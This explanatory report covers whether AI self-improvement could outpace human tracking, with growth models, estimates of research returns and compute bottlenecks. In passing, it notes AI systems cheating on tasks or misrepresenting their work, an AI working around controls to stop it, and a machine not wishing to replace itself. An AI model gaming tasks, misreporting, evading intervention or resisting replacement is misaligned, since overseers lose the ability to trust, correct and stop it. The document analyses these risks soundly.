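# Whether AI Self-Improvement Could Outpace Human Tracking, and Whether a Fast Takeoff Would Extend to Robots

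## What does it mean for AI to improve itself faster than people can track?

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. The loop can include people, as it does now. For decades the idea was mostly a thought experiment. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. They are concerned that this could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less. At that speed, people might no longer be able to measure, check or stop the progress.

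### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its day. It is a large neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from billions of numerical settings adjusted during training. Work on a new one begins with ideas, such as a change to the network's design, a new kind of training data, or a better way of rewarding correct answers. Researchers test these ideas in much smaller experiments because testing each one at full size would cost too much. The ideas that work go into the training run, in which a very large number of chips repeatedly adjust the settings, a process that can take three months or more. Staff then evaluate the model's abilities and dangers, use it inside the company, and eventually release it to customers.

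AI now takes part in most of this. AI systems write and debug code, run experiments, generate artificial training data and, in some situations, predict which research ideas will work better than human experts do. They also sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done, and people have to step in. The loop closes when a company uses a new model internally, because it can set the model to work on its successor almost at once. Chan and colleagues point out that much automation could happen this way before anyone outside the company sees it.

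### Good's argument

I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its classic form. Good was a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. His reasoning fits into a few lines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
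3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good did not state the fourth step. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) spells it out as a chain in which one AI creates a second, which creates a third. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that later quotations often drop. According to the extracts on organism.earth, he also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but that doesn't affect whether his argument is sound.

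The first three steps are hard to dispute if one accepts the definition, but "unquestionably" is too strong, because each gain could be smaller than the last. If the first gain is 10 points and each later gain is half the one before, the total will never exceed 20 points, even if the chain goes on forever. Good needed a further premise, that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. The philosopher David Chalmers later called this the proportionality thesis. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection in economic terms, arguing that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if a scarce input limits the loop.

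Even a machine that could design a much better one might not do so. Good (1962) himself noted that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself, though he thought people could get round this by letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

### Bostrom's formulation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, turned Good's "unquestionably" into a question about two quantities. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* gives his formula:

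rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to do so. Bostrom expected effort to rise as AI neared human level, first because success would attract money and attention, and then because the AI would begin to supply the effort itself. He called the point where the AI supplies most of the effort the "crossover".

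If effort after the crossover grows in proportion to the system's intelligence, the formula's outcome depends on how difficulty changes. If difficulty stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, the increases in effort and difficulty cancel, and intelligence grows linearly, with no explosion. If difficulty falls, growth is faster than exponential. The formula doesn't provide a way to measure intelligence, and MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* stresses that Bostrom offered his equations "for illustration only". One of his example curves reaches infinity at 18 months, and he noted that physical limits would intervene before then.

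Bostrom thought the difficulty of improving AI was likely to fall, but this is the weaker half of his case. One of his reasons was that a human-level AI could quickly read everything on the internet. A participant in the reading group asked why a system able to read that fast would not have read most of the internet before reaching human level. Developers have since supported this objection by training their models on internet text from the start. Most one-off gains of this sort are made before a machine reaches human level, so the argument depends on the growth of effort.

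### The dispute over takeoff speed

Bostrom classified takeoffs, the transitions from human-level AI to superintelligence, by how long they take. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He considered a fast or moderate takeoff likely. Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already debated takeoff speed at length in what became known as the Foom Debate.

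In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) framed the disagreement as being about how much an AI gains from using its intelligence to become more intelligent. If the returns are low, self-improvement stalls because each further gain takes exponentially more computing. Hanson's view, as Yudkowsky reconstructed it without Hanson's confirmation, was that returns would resemble those of the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for many decades. On this view, a single AI would be tiny beside an economy of seven billion people. Machines would gradually take over cognitive work, and growth would speed up until the economy doubled every month to every year. This would be a huge upheaval, but people would have some chance to react.

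Yudkowsky expected much higher returns. He argued that human evolution did not need exponentially more time to produce each large gain in cognitive performance. His second argument was that people could not use agriculture, science or computers to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could rewrite its own software or acquire more hardware. He therefore expected its growth to be much steeper than anything in human history. The second argument seems stronger to me because evolution is quite unlike engineering.

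Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took over the gradualist side of the debate with a 2018 post called *Takeoff Speeds*. Hanson had expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, but *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* observes that rapid progress in machine learning made that position less relevant. Christiano's argument, which does not depend on uploads, is that a cruder version of a technology is usually easier to build, and a cruder version of a powerful AI would have almost as large an impact, so the world should already be changing fast before the powerful AI arrives. Defenders of a fast takeoff reply that humans achieved vastly more than chimpanzees with brains that were not very different. Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for scientific ability, whereas developers work hard to make each AI useful. He still gave a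 fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

Christiano also proposed a test, quoted by AI Impacts, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and likewise over eight years before it doubles in two. Even doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times the world economy's current rate. Economists could apply this test, but it classifies takeoffs by output, which may be the wrong measure. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves gradually but remains a small share of the economy until it suddenly dominates, so output jumps even though the technology advanced slowly. Because this report is about AI capability, "fast takeoff" will mean, from here on, a passage from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI in about a year or less.

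### Help, compounding and outrunning

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Two of the economists behind the Cunningham paper list the main senses in a research note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Some people use the term for any feedback from AI into the making of AI. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for a process that runs without people. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Yudkowsky, who popularised the phrase, meant improvement in a system's capacity to improve, as opposed to improvement at its tasks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the loop can run through a whole research organisation of people, AI agents, automated tests and computers, and doesn't require a single program that edits its own code.

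This matters because people often present evidence for a weak sense as evidence for a strong one. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that developers have for years used older models to write code for newer ones (*What is recursive self-improvement?*, published by Fortune, 2026). He is right, and this shows that AI helps AI research, but not that the help compounds, meaning that improvements feed back strongly enough for progress to sustain itself. Even if the help does compound, AI might not improve faster than people can track.

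A tool can help its makers without its improvements compounding. *Superintelligence 6* gives the hypothetical example of Google making its search engine 10% faster to use. Google's employees also search the web, so the improvement speeds up their own work. But they spend perhaps 0.5% of their hours searching, so it saves them only 0.05% of their time. That saving is one two-hundredth of the original 10% gain, and the next round's would be smaller still. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that AI does speed up its own development, but still too weakly to keep progress accelerating on its own.

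Yudkowsky gives the first nuclear reactor as an example of compounding growth that people kept up with. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite until each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones. The neutron count then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, about a 16,000-fold increase, and Fermi shut the pile down as planned. He had time to do so because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged with a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Whether people can keep up therefore depends on how long each cycle takes as well as how much it adds.

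*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats rapid growth as neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that self-improvement has become self-sustaining. Capability can rise quickly because companies are buying more chips, even if AI is contributing little to its own improvement. Self-improvement that does compound can also look slow for a while if its effects are delayed.

### What tracking involves

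Fermi's team had instruments that recorded the neutron level. They understood the physics well enough to calculate in advance at which layer of bricks the reaction would sustain itself, so they could tell whether the readings made sense. They also had a control rod to stop the reaction. Tracking AI progress similarly involves measuring how fast AI advances, checking the work that produces the advance, and being able to intervene in time. Intervening may be harder with AI. As Yudkowsky remarks, uranium bricks don't push the rod back out, but an AI pursuing a goal might well work around an obstacle.

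AI can improve too fast for one kind of tracking but not for others. A company can measure exactly how much of its code AI wrote long after its engineers have become unable to read and check it all. It can also halt a training run without knowing how capable the model has become, although it may then not realise that it should. Much depends on who is tracking. A company's staff may see an acceleration months before a government does, because the company uses its newest systems internally first. Ord adds that bigger jumps between releases would deprive society of the chance to learn from the harms of moderately powerful systems.

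Researchers rely on two measures of AI capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many standard tests into a single score. It jointly estimates how difficult each test is and how capable each model is, so models that took different tests can be compared. The points have no natural unit, and a model with twice the score is not twice as capable. METR's time horizon is easier to picture. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to an AI system, and finds the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. A one-hour horizon means that the system fails about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, not that the system itself works for an hour. Cunningham and colleagues use the index in their calculations but acknowledge that both measures have flaws.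 Both describe what a finished model can do, and neither measures how much AI contributed to making it.

### Software, chips and robots

Good wrote of machines designing machines. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes several feedback loops through which AI could improve itself. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and code that run on a fixed stock of chips. In the chip loops, AI designs better chips, or AI and robots build more chip factories. Forethought treats robots mainly as a means of producing chips, but robots can also form their own loop by building more robots and the factories and supplies they need.

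Unlike the software loop, the loops that involve construction depend on embodied AI, meaning AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot arm, vehicle or humanoid.

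## When would self-improvement speed up, and when would it fade out?

The software loop is the easiest to model because the stock of chips is fixed. Economists who study innovation have a formula for how much each improvement adds to the next, a question Good left open. Researchers can at least try to measure the formula's terms, unlike Bostrom's "intelligence".

### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones introduced the formula in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity across a whole economy. In Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, researchers apply it to software. Let A be the level of software, so that when A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI work. Let L be research effort, roughly the number of researchers at work. Then:

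growth rate of A = k × L^a ÷ A^b

The growth rate is a percentage per year, and k is a constant. The exponent a describes how much extra researchers help. If a is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. Economists usually assume a is no higher than 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent b describes how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. If b is 1, doubling the quality of the software halves its growth rate if the number of researchers stays the same.

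Now suppose that AI does all of the research. On fixed chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. The condition for acceleration follows:

1. Put A in place of L. The growth rate becomes proportional to A^a ÷ A^b, which is A^(a − b).
2. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(a − b).
3. If a is larger than b, this factor is above 1 and progress accelerates. If a equals b, progress holds steady. If a is smaller than b, progress slows.
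4. The ratio a/b is called r, the returns to research effort, so progress accelerates when r is above 1.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, describe r as the number of times output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. They use cumulative effort because technology builds on all earlier work, so a company that doubles its research staff doesn't immediately double its technology.

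The ratio a/b measures the same thing as r. When research effort and software both grow at steady rates, cumulative effort grows at the same rate as effort, and L^a must rise exactly as fast as A^b. If a is twice b, software therefore doubles twice each time effort doubles, so r is 2.

People still do part of the research today, so better software raises research effort by less than this model assumes. Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition that covers partial automation. They add up the percentage increases in software's yearly improvement from every route by which a 1% rise in software can speed it up. Progress accelerates without outside help if the total is above 1%. Under full automation the total is (1 − b) + a, which is above 1 exactly when a is larger than b. They stress that the strength of each route can change over time, so a loop that is accelerating now may not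 keep accelerating.

### A worked example

Suppose a is 1 and the first doubling of software after full automation takes six months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| r | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6 | nearly 27 years |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 6, 4.8, 3.8, 3.0 | about 26 months |

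At r = 0.7, software never stops improving, but the feedback grows too weak to sustain the pace. At r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 79% as long as the last. If the first takes 6 months, any number of doublings will take no more than 6 ÷ (1 − 0.794), or about 29 months, in total. Taken literally, the formula implies that software would become infinitely good within that time.

No real system could follow the series that far. The twentieth doubling would take about two days, the thirtieth about five hours and the fortieth about half an hour. Training a frontier model already takes as long as the fourth doubling. Ord is not sure anyone in the field believes the infinity is real. He treats it as physicists treat infinities, as a sign that some factor the model leaves out must dominate before that date. The model can still be useful if it fits a large part of the growth before then.

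Human population growth is a real example of shortening doubling times. According to Davidson and colleagues, the population was about 200 million in the year 0 and took about 1,100 years to double. The next doublings took about 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. A larger population could farm more land and came up with better ways to farm it. Population growth has slowed since the 1960s, which nobody could have predicted from the earlier doublings alone.

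If r is close to 1, it matters fairly little whether it is above or below 1. At r = 1.05, if the first doubling again takes six months, progress would take nearly 14 years to become ten times as fast. By then software would have improved by a factor of about 10^21, which is probably far beyond any physical limit. At r = 0.95, progress would slow by only about 30% over the first ten doublings. A fast takeoff through software alone requires r to stay well above 1 for a while.

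### Where diminishing returns come from

The main evidence that ideas become harder to find comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. Across a range of industries, products and firms, they found that the number of researchers rose substantially while their productivity fell sharply. Their best-known example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Keeping up that doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

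The finding shows that b is above zero, meaning that a fixed number of researchers would make slower and slower progress. It doesn't show that r is below 1, so self-improvement need not fade out. An 18-fold increase in researchers is a little over four doublings. If chip density doubled every two years or so over the same four decades, it doubled about twenty times. Each doubling of researchers therefore went with nearly five doublings of density, even though ideas were getting harder to find. Davidson and colleagues likewise put r for chip technology at about 5 when they count all the inputs to the research.

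The value of r varies widely by field. For the whole US economy, Bloom and his co-authors found an r of about 0.32, and Epoch AI got about 0.25 when it repeated the analysis. If AI software had a similar r, automating the research would speed up progress only temporarily.

Automation could also make research effort grow much faster than it ever has. Chan and colleagues calculate that a fully automated research workforce would grow 100-fold in months or years if efficiency kept improving at today's rate. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

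### Estimates of r for software

The best data on software research come from computer chess. The developers of Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, record the tests they run on proposed changes. Epoch AI used the number of tests to measure research effort, and converted each gain in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain. It estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could plausibly be 1 or higher.

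Estimates for other kinds of software are mostly higher and less reliable. Davidson and colleagues list Epoch AI's figures as about 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Epoch AI gives more weight to chess because its best data are for chess.

The estimates that now matter most to the debate come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They cover three AI subfields: computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. The central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models. The 90% range for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above 1. The ranges for the other two, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend below 1, so progress there might well slow down.

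These numbers are based on little data. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the papers published in each subfield. For software, they had only one average growth rate per subfield, estimated from how much less training newer algorithms need to match older results, and they assumed that progress had been constant. They started from a broad assumption in which steady growth was the typical outcome and updated it on that single figure, so the starting assumption is bound to influence the answer.

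Counting papers also misses research that crosses from one subfield to another. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, uses residual connections, a technique that owes a lot to computer vision research. A count of language papers leaves that research out. Adding every computer vision paper would be no better, because most have nothing to do with language models.

Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, using figures from OpenAI for 2022 to 2025 in place of papers. OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency grew about threefold. They gave computing two thirds of the weight, in line with its estimated share of research spending. If staff get the remaining third, the combined inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than software efficiency, and r is about 0.96. This method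 leaves out academic research, from which the companies also benefit. Academic inputs probably grew more slowly, so including them would raise r.

For language models, two methods used by the same researchers give one estimate above 1 and one below. Neither estimate accounts for the need to test ideas on scarce chips. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if experiment compute stayed fixed, all their estimates might need to be cut to a third of their value, which would put every one below 1.

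### The tenfold calculation

Chan and colleagues used the Ho and Whitfill estimates to work out how quickly progress could accelerate. They set aside limits on computing power and data, assumed that AI does all the research, and took these steps:

1. They averaged the central estimates for the three subfields, which gave a = 1.40 and b = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, and r is about 1.39.
2. Each doubling of software then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.
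3. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, software has to double about 8.5 times. They rounded this up to nine doublings.
4. They assumed that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is a recent estimate of how fast software now improves the efficiency of training.
5. Nine doublings then take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

After about a year and a half, AI would progress ten times as fast as it does today and would advance as much in five weeks as it now does in a year.

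The arithmetic is right, but the value of a looks too high. With a = 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill themselves call values above 1 unrealistic. They say the data are too poor to estimate a and b separately, but they hope the ratio between them is still about right. However, the speed of acceleration also depends on the difference between a and b. If r stays at 1.39 and a is 1, the difference shrinks from 0.39 to 0.28, and the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months. If a is 0.5, it takes about 44 months. These would still be dramatic changes, but people would have considerably longer to react.

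The length of the first doubling matters just as much, because every later doubling scales with it. Ho and Whitfill's own figure of threefold growth a year implies a doubling time of about seven and a half months. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on a basic measure of text prediction fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That means training efficiency doubled about every nine months. If the first doubling took nine months, with the same a and b, the tenfold acceleration would take nearly three years. Slower past progress would also mean a lower r, since r compares the growth of software with the growth of research effort.

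However, the calculation leaves out any jump at the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. A model uses roughly half a million tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. The chips could therefore do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ today. Even if most of the additional AI researchers were of little use, the first doubling after full automation could take less than 4.5 months.

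The figure of a year and a half is therefore best read as an illustration that values of r within the measured range are high enough to produce a very large acceleration soon after full automation, provided nothing else slows progress.

### Whether past values would hold

Using past data to predict an automated future raises further problems, beginning with how researchers measure software. The model assumes that software that is twice as good can run twice as many AI researchers. This is true of runtime efficiency, which is how much computing a finished AI system needs to do a given task. But most of the estimates for AI measure training efficiency, which is how much computing it takes to make a system of a given ability. Better training efficiency gives a company a more capable system, and nobody knows how many additional researchers that is worth.

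A huge number of mediocre researchers may never find what one brilliant researcher would, and as Ho and Whitfill remark, infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world. If so, estimates based on efficiency understate r. But intelligence may also have grown much more slowly than efficiency, in which case measuring it directly would give a lower r. Ord points out that the standard model describes an explosion of labour and does not cover intelligence as such. He sees the model as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that was more productive.

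Past software progress also took place while computing power was growing very quickly. Some improvements, such as the transformer, bring large gains when there is a lot of computing power for training but fairly small ones when there is little. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that r would be lower than estimates based on historical data if the supply of chips were fixed or growing slowly. They also mention that most estimates leave out improvements to a model after its main training and better ways for models to use tools, and including these would raise the estimates.

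The formula would also have to be extrapolated a long way. Economists have tested it on economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion could multiply research effort by thousands within a few years. Some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, which limits how many can usefully work at once. The formula has no such limit, so it implies that infinitely many researchers could make infinite progress in five minutes. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed an alternative formula in which the current level of software limits how much extra research effort can achieve. It fits the problem better, but Ho and Whitfill note that its terms are harder to estimate.

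The formula's exact shape matters less for the near future. Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. In one of his examples, the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of A. If A starts at 2 and the first doubling takes six months, the next three take about 3.5, 2.5 and 1.9 months. These doublings are shorter than those at r = 1.5, but the sum of all the doubling times has no upper limit, so A never reaches infinity. Anyone living through the first ten or twenty doublings would find growth extremely fast in either case.

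### How far software could improve

Software cannot improve forever on fixed chips, because any task takes some minimum amount of computing. Chan and colleagues therefore accept that r must eventually fall below 1, and Davidson and colleagues describe any acceleration as one part of an S-curve, which steepens and later flattens. Chan and colleagues say it is uncertain how much progress is possible before software reaches its limits. The tenfold calculation requires software to become about 360 times as efficient. That is less than the 700-fold improvement since 2019 on the GPT-2 measure, but it would have to come on top of that improvement.

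Researchers can learn little from past growth about how close the ceiling is. In the simplest equation for an S-curve, which Ord gives in a footnote, growth is 1% slower than it would be without a ceiling when the system has reached a hundredth of that ceiling, 10% slower at a tenth, and 50% slower at half. Estimates of software progress are far too rough to detect a slowdown of 1%, or even 10%, so researchers could measure a steady trend for years and still not know whether software had room to improve tenfold or a millionfold.

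The decline in r could also begin well before software gets near its limits, as researchers use up the easier ideas. Suppose that r starts at 1.5, with a first doubling of six months and a = 1 as before, and falls evenly to 1 over ten doublings. Progress would then peak at about four times its starting pace. If r had stayed at 1.5, progress would have reached ten times its starting pace by the same point and would still have been accelerating. But the thousandfold improvement would arrive only slightly later, after about 29 months instead of 26, because the slow early doublings take up most of the time in both cases.

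## Which slow steps could hold the loop back?

In the growth model, the only thing that slows progress is that ideas get harder to find. Real AI research also includes steps that more AI researchers may not be able to speed up, such as judgements only people can make, experiments that need scarce chips, and training runs that last months. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that people in the field raised possible constraints of this kind in 16 interviews. Computing power came up in 11 interviews and data in five. Some interviewees saw computing power as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more, while others saw physical limits that might rule out explosive growth.

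### Tasks that still need people

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. If a fraction f of the work runs S times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/S)

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and AI does 90 hours' worth of it 100 times faster. That part now takes 0.9 hours and the other 10 hours stay at human speed, so the project takes 10.9 hours, which is about 9.2 times faster. Even with an infinitely fast AI it would take 10 hours, so the speed-up can't exceed 10 times. Moving people from the automated tasks to the remaining ones doesn't raise this limit, because running ten times as many projects already takes up all their time.

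Duraisamy's *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) applies Amdahl's law to science in general. If AI made 40% of the work 90 times faster, the work as a whole would go only about 65% faster. He admits that the analysis is simplistic and holds the bottlenecks fixed.

For AI research, the outcome depends on that assumption. In the 100-hour project, making the AI ten times faster again would raise the speed-up only from 9.2 to 9.9. Cutting the human part from 10% to 5% would raise it to nearly 17, and cutting it to 1% to about 50. Once AI is much faster than people, further acceleration depends mostly on how quickly it takes over the tasks that people still do, because the limit on the speed-up doubles only when the human share halves.

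*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this race across several research sectors. Progress or automation in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedbacks together outweigh diminishing returns, and bottlenecks do not overturn the result if automation advances fast enough. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5% of research in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. The result depends on these conditions, and part of the growth comes from outside the software loop. Chan and colleagues cite it as indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion, but acknowledge that nobody has data on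 which tasks will stay hard or how strongly they would hold research back.

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by the economist Benjamin Jones, names three things that would have to be measured in any field: the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The interviews suggest where humans might keep a share of the tasks. Optimists and sceptics alike often expected AI to find it harder to come up with research ideas than to carry them out. Two participants said, more precisely, that AI can easily produce many ideas but has trouble telling the good ones from the bad. This may not protect the human share for long, since in some situations AI systems already predict better than experts which ideas will work.

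### Chips for experiments

Even if AI could do every research task, it would still need chips to test its ideas, and in the software loop the stock of chips is fixed. How much that matters depends on whether research labour and experiment compute are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, AI can make up for running fewer experiments by thinking more, for instance about which experiments to run and how to design them. If they are complements, more of one is of little use without more of the other, just as extra bakers are of little use without extra ovens.

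Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is zero, research needs them in fixed proportions, so extra labour without extra compute achieves nothing.

When σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort however many AI researchers there are. In the standard formula, with equal weight on labour and compute, the cap is 2^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)) times the starting level. Forethought's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a case equivalent to a σ of about 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. The cap rises steeply with σ, from 2 times the starting level at 0.5 to 16 times at 0.8 and 512 times at 0.9.

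A ceiling of 30 would rule out endless acceleration, because once research effort reached it, new ideas would keep getting harder to find and progress would slow again. But before that slowdown, AI might make as much progress in about 12 days as researchers now make in a year. So even if labour and compute are complements, a fast takeoff remains possible unless σ is well below 1.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ for AI companies. They worked out what it would imply for self-improvement once AI could fully replace human researchers:

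- If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when r is above 1, as in the simple growth model.
- If σ is exactly 1, r has to clear a higher bar. With two thirds of the weight on compute, it has to be above 3, which amounts to cutting the estimates of r to a third.
- If σ is below 1, progress keeps accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case a fixed number of human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

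One study estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers, from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If σ is above 1, a 1% fall in that relative price leads companies to raise their computing per employee by more than 1%, which means they are substituting computing for researchers. The estimate was 2.58, which implies that compute would not stop a software explosion.

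Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. Instead of measuring raw computing power, they counted how many experiments near the size of a frontier model a company could afford, because frontier models have grown enormously and a test on a small model may not show what will work on a large one. The price of such an experiment has risen faster than wages. With this change, they estimated σ at −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without additional frontier-sized experiments.

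The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions, and neither estimate is solid. Companies do not publish how much computing they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was a third of the computing used for training, at every company in every year, because The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption matters most for the estimate near zero, because it implies that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed and puts training compute on both sides of the equation. If headcounts had also stayed constant, the calculation would have given a σ of exactly zero, whatever its true value. Headcounts did grow, so the assumption doesn't fully determine the result, but Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

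The higher estimate has problems too. Companies bought more computing per employee as computing got cheaper, but they may have done so because they had found that larger models worked better. Whitfill and Wu tried to correct for this by using local wages for skilled workers, and got similar answers. But using only data from 2020 onwards lowered the estimate to 1.49 (standard error 0.67), and calculating the price of computing in a different way lowered it to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every check, but 0.89 is on the other side of the dividing line. With equal weights, an estimate of 0.89 would cap research effort at about 300 times the starting level, which would hardly be a constraint in the early years.

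The answer depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models to much larger ones, and that further research could plausibly improve these methods. Better algorithms don't remove the bottleneck on their own, because they make the experiments and the frontier model equally more efficient, so the company can still run only the same number of frontier-sized tests. The company could avoid this for a while by holding its largest model at a fixed level of ability. Every gain in efficiency would then allow more experiments at that level, but the company would have to delay the more capable model.

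The experiments also compete for chips with the AI researchers who design them. Cunningham and colleagues list the computing needed for running AI systems, for experiments and for training as possible bottlenecks. The estimate of 20 million AI researchers assumed that OpenAI would devote all the chips it has for running models to research. If it used some of those chips for experiments instead, it would have fewer AI researchers.

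### How long each cycle takes

Even with plenty of chips and no tasks left for humans, each turn of the loop takes time. Ord calls this the generation time, by analogy with the time between one infection and the next in an epidemic. The growth model's equation leaves it out by treating improvement as continuous, as though a better algorithm made the AI researchers more productive the moment they discovered it.

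In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in which generation time shrinks. Suppose AI takes over doubling the speed of computers, and each doubling makes the AI think twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. A graph of computer speed would have a vertical asymptote at four years, the date at which speed would reach infinity.

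Ord shows that the shrinking is essential:

1. If a turn of the loop can never take less than some minimum time, only a finite number of turns can happen before any given date.
2. Each turn adds a finite amount to the AI's capability.
3. Capability is therefore finite on every date, however quickly the gains grow from one turn to the next.

Generation time also has to fall quickly enough. If successive turns of the loop take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit. If each turn instead takes half as long as the one before, the total never exceeds two years, however many turns there are. The size of the gains matters far less, because when turns shorten this quickly, even adding the same small amount each time would produce an asymptote.

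Growth can be extremely fast without reaching infinity in a finite time. If each turn takes six months and adds the square of the current level, a starting level of 2 rises to 6, then 42, then 1,806, and is about 3.3 million after two years. If the same rule applied continuously, the level would reach infinity after three months, halfway through the first turn. Ord's earlier example with the logarithm belonged to a narrow band of formulas that grow faster than exponentially but never reach infinity in a finite time. When generation time has a minimum, all faster-than-exponential growth is of this kind, and Ord regards this kind as the default.

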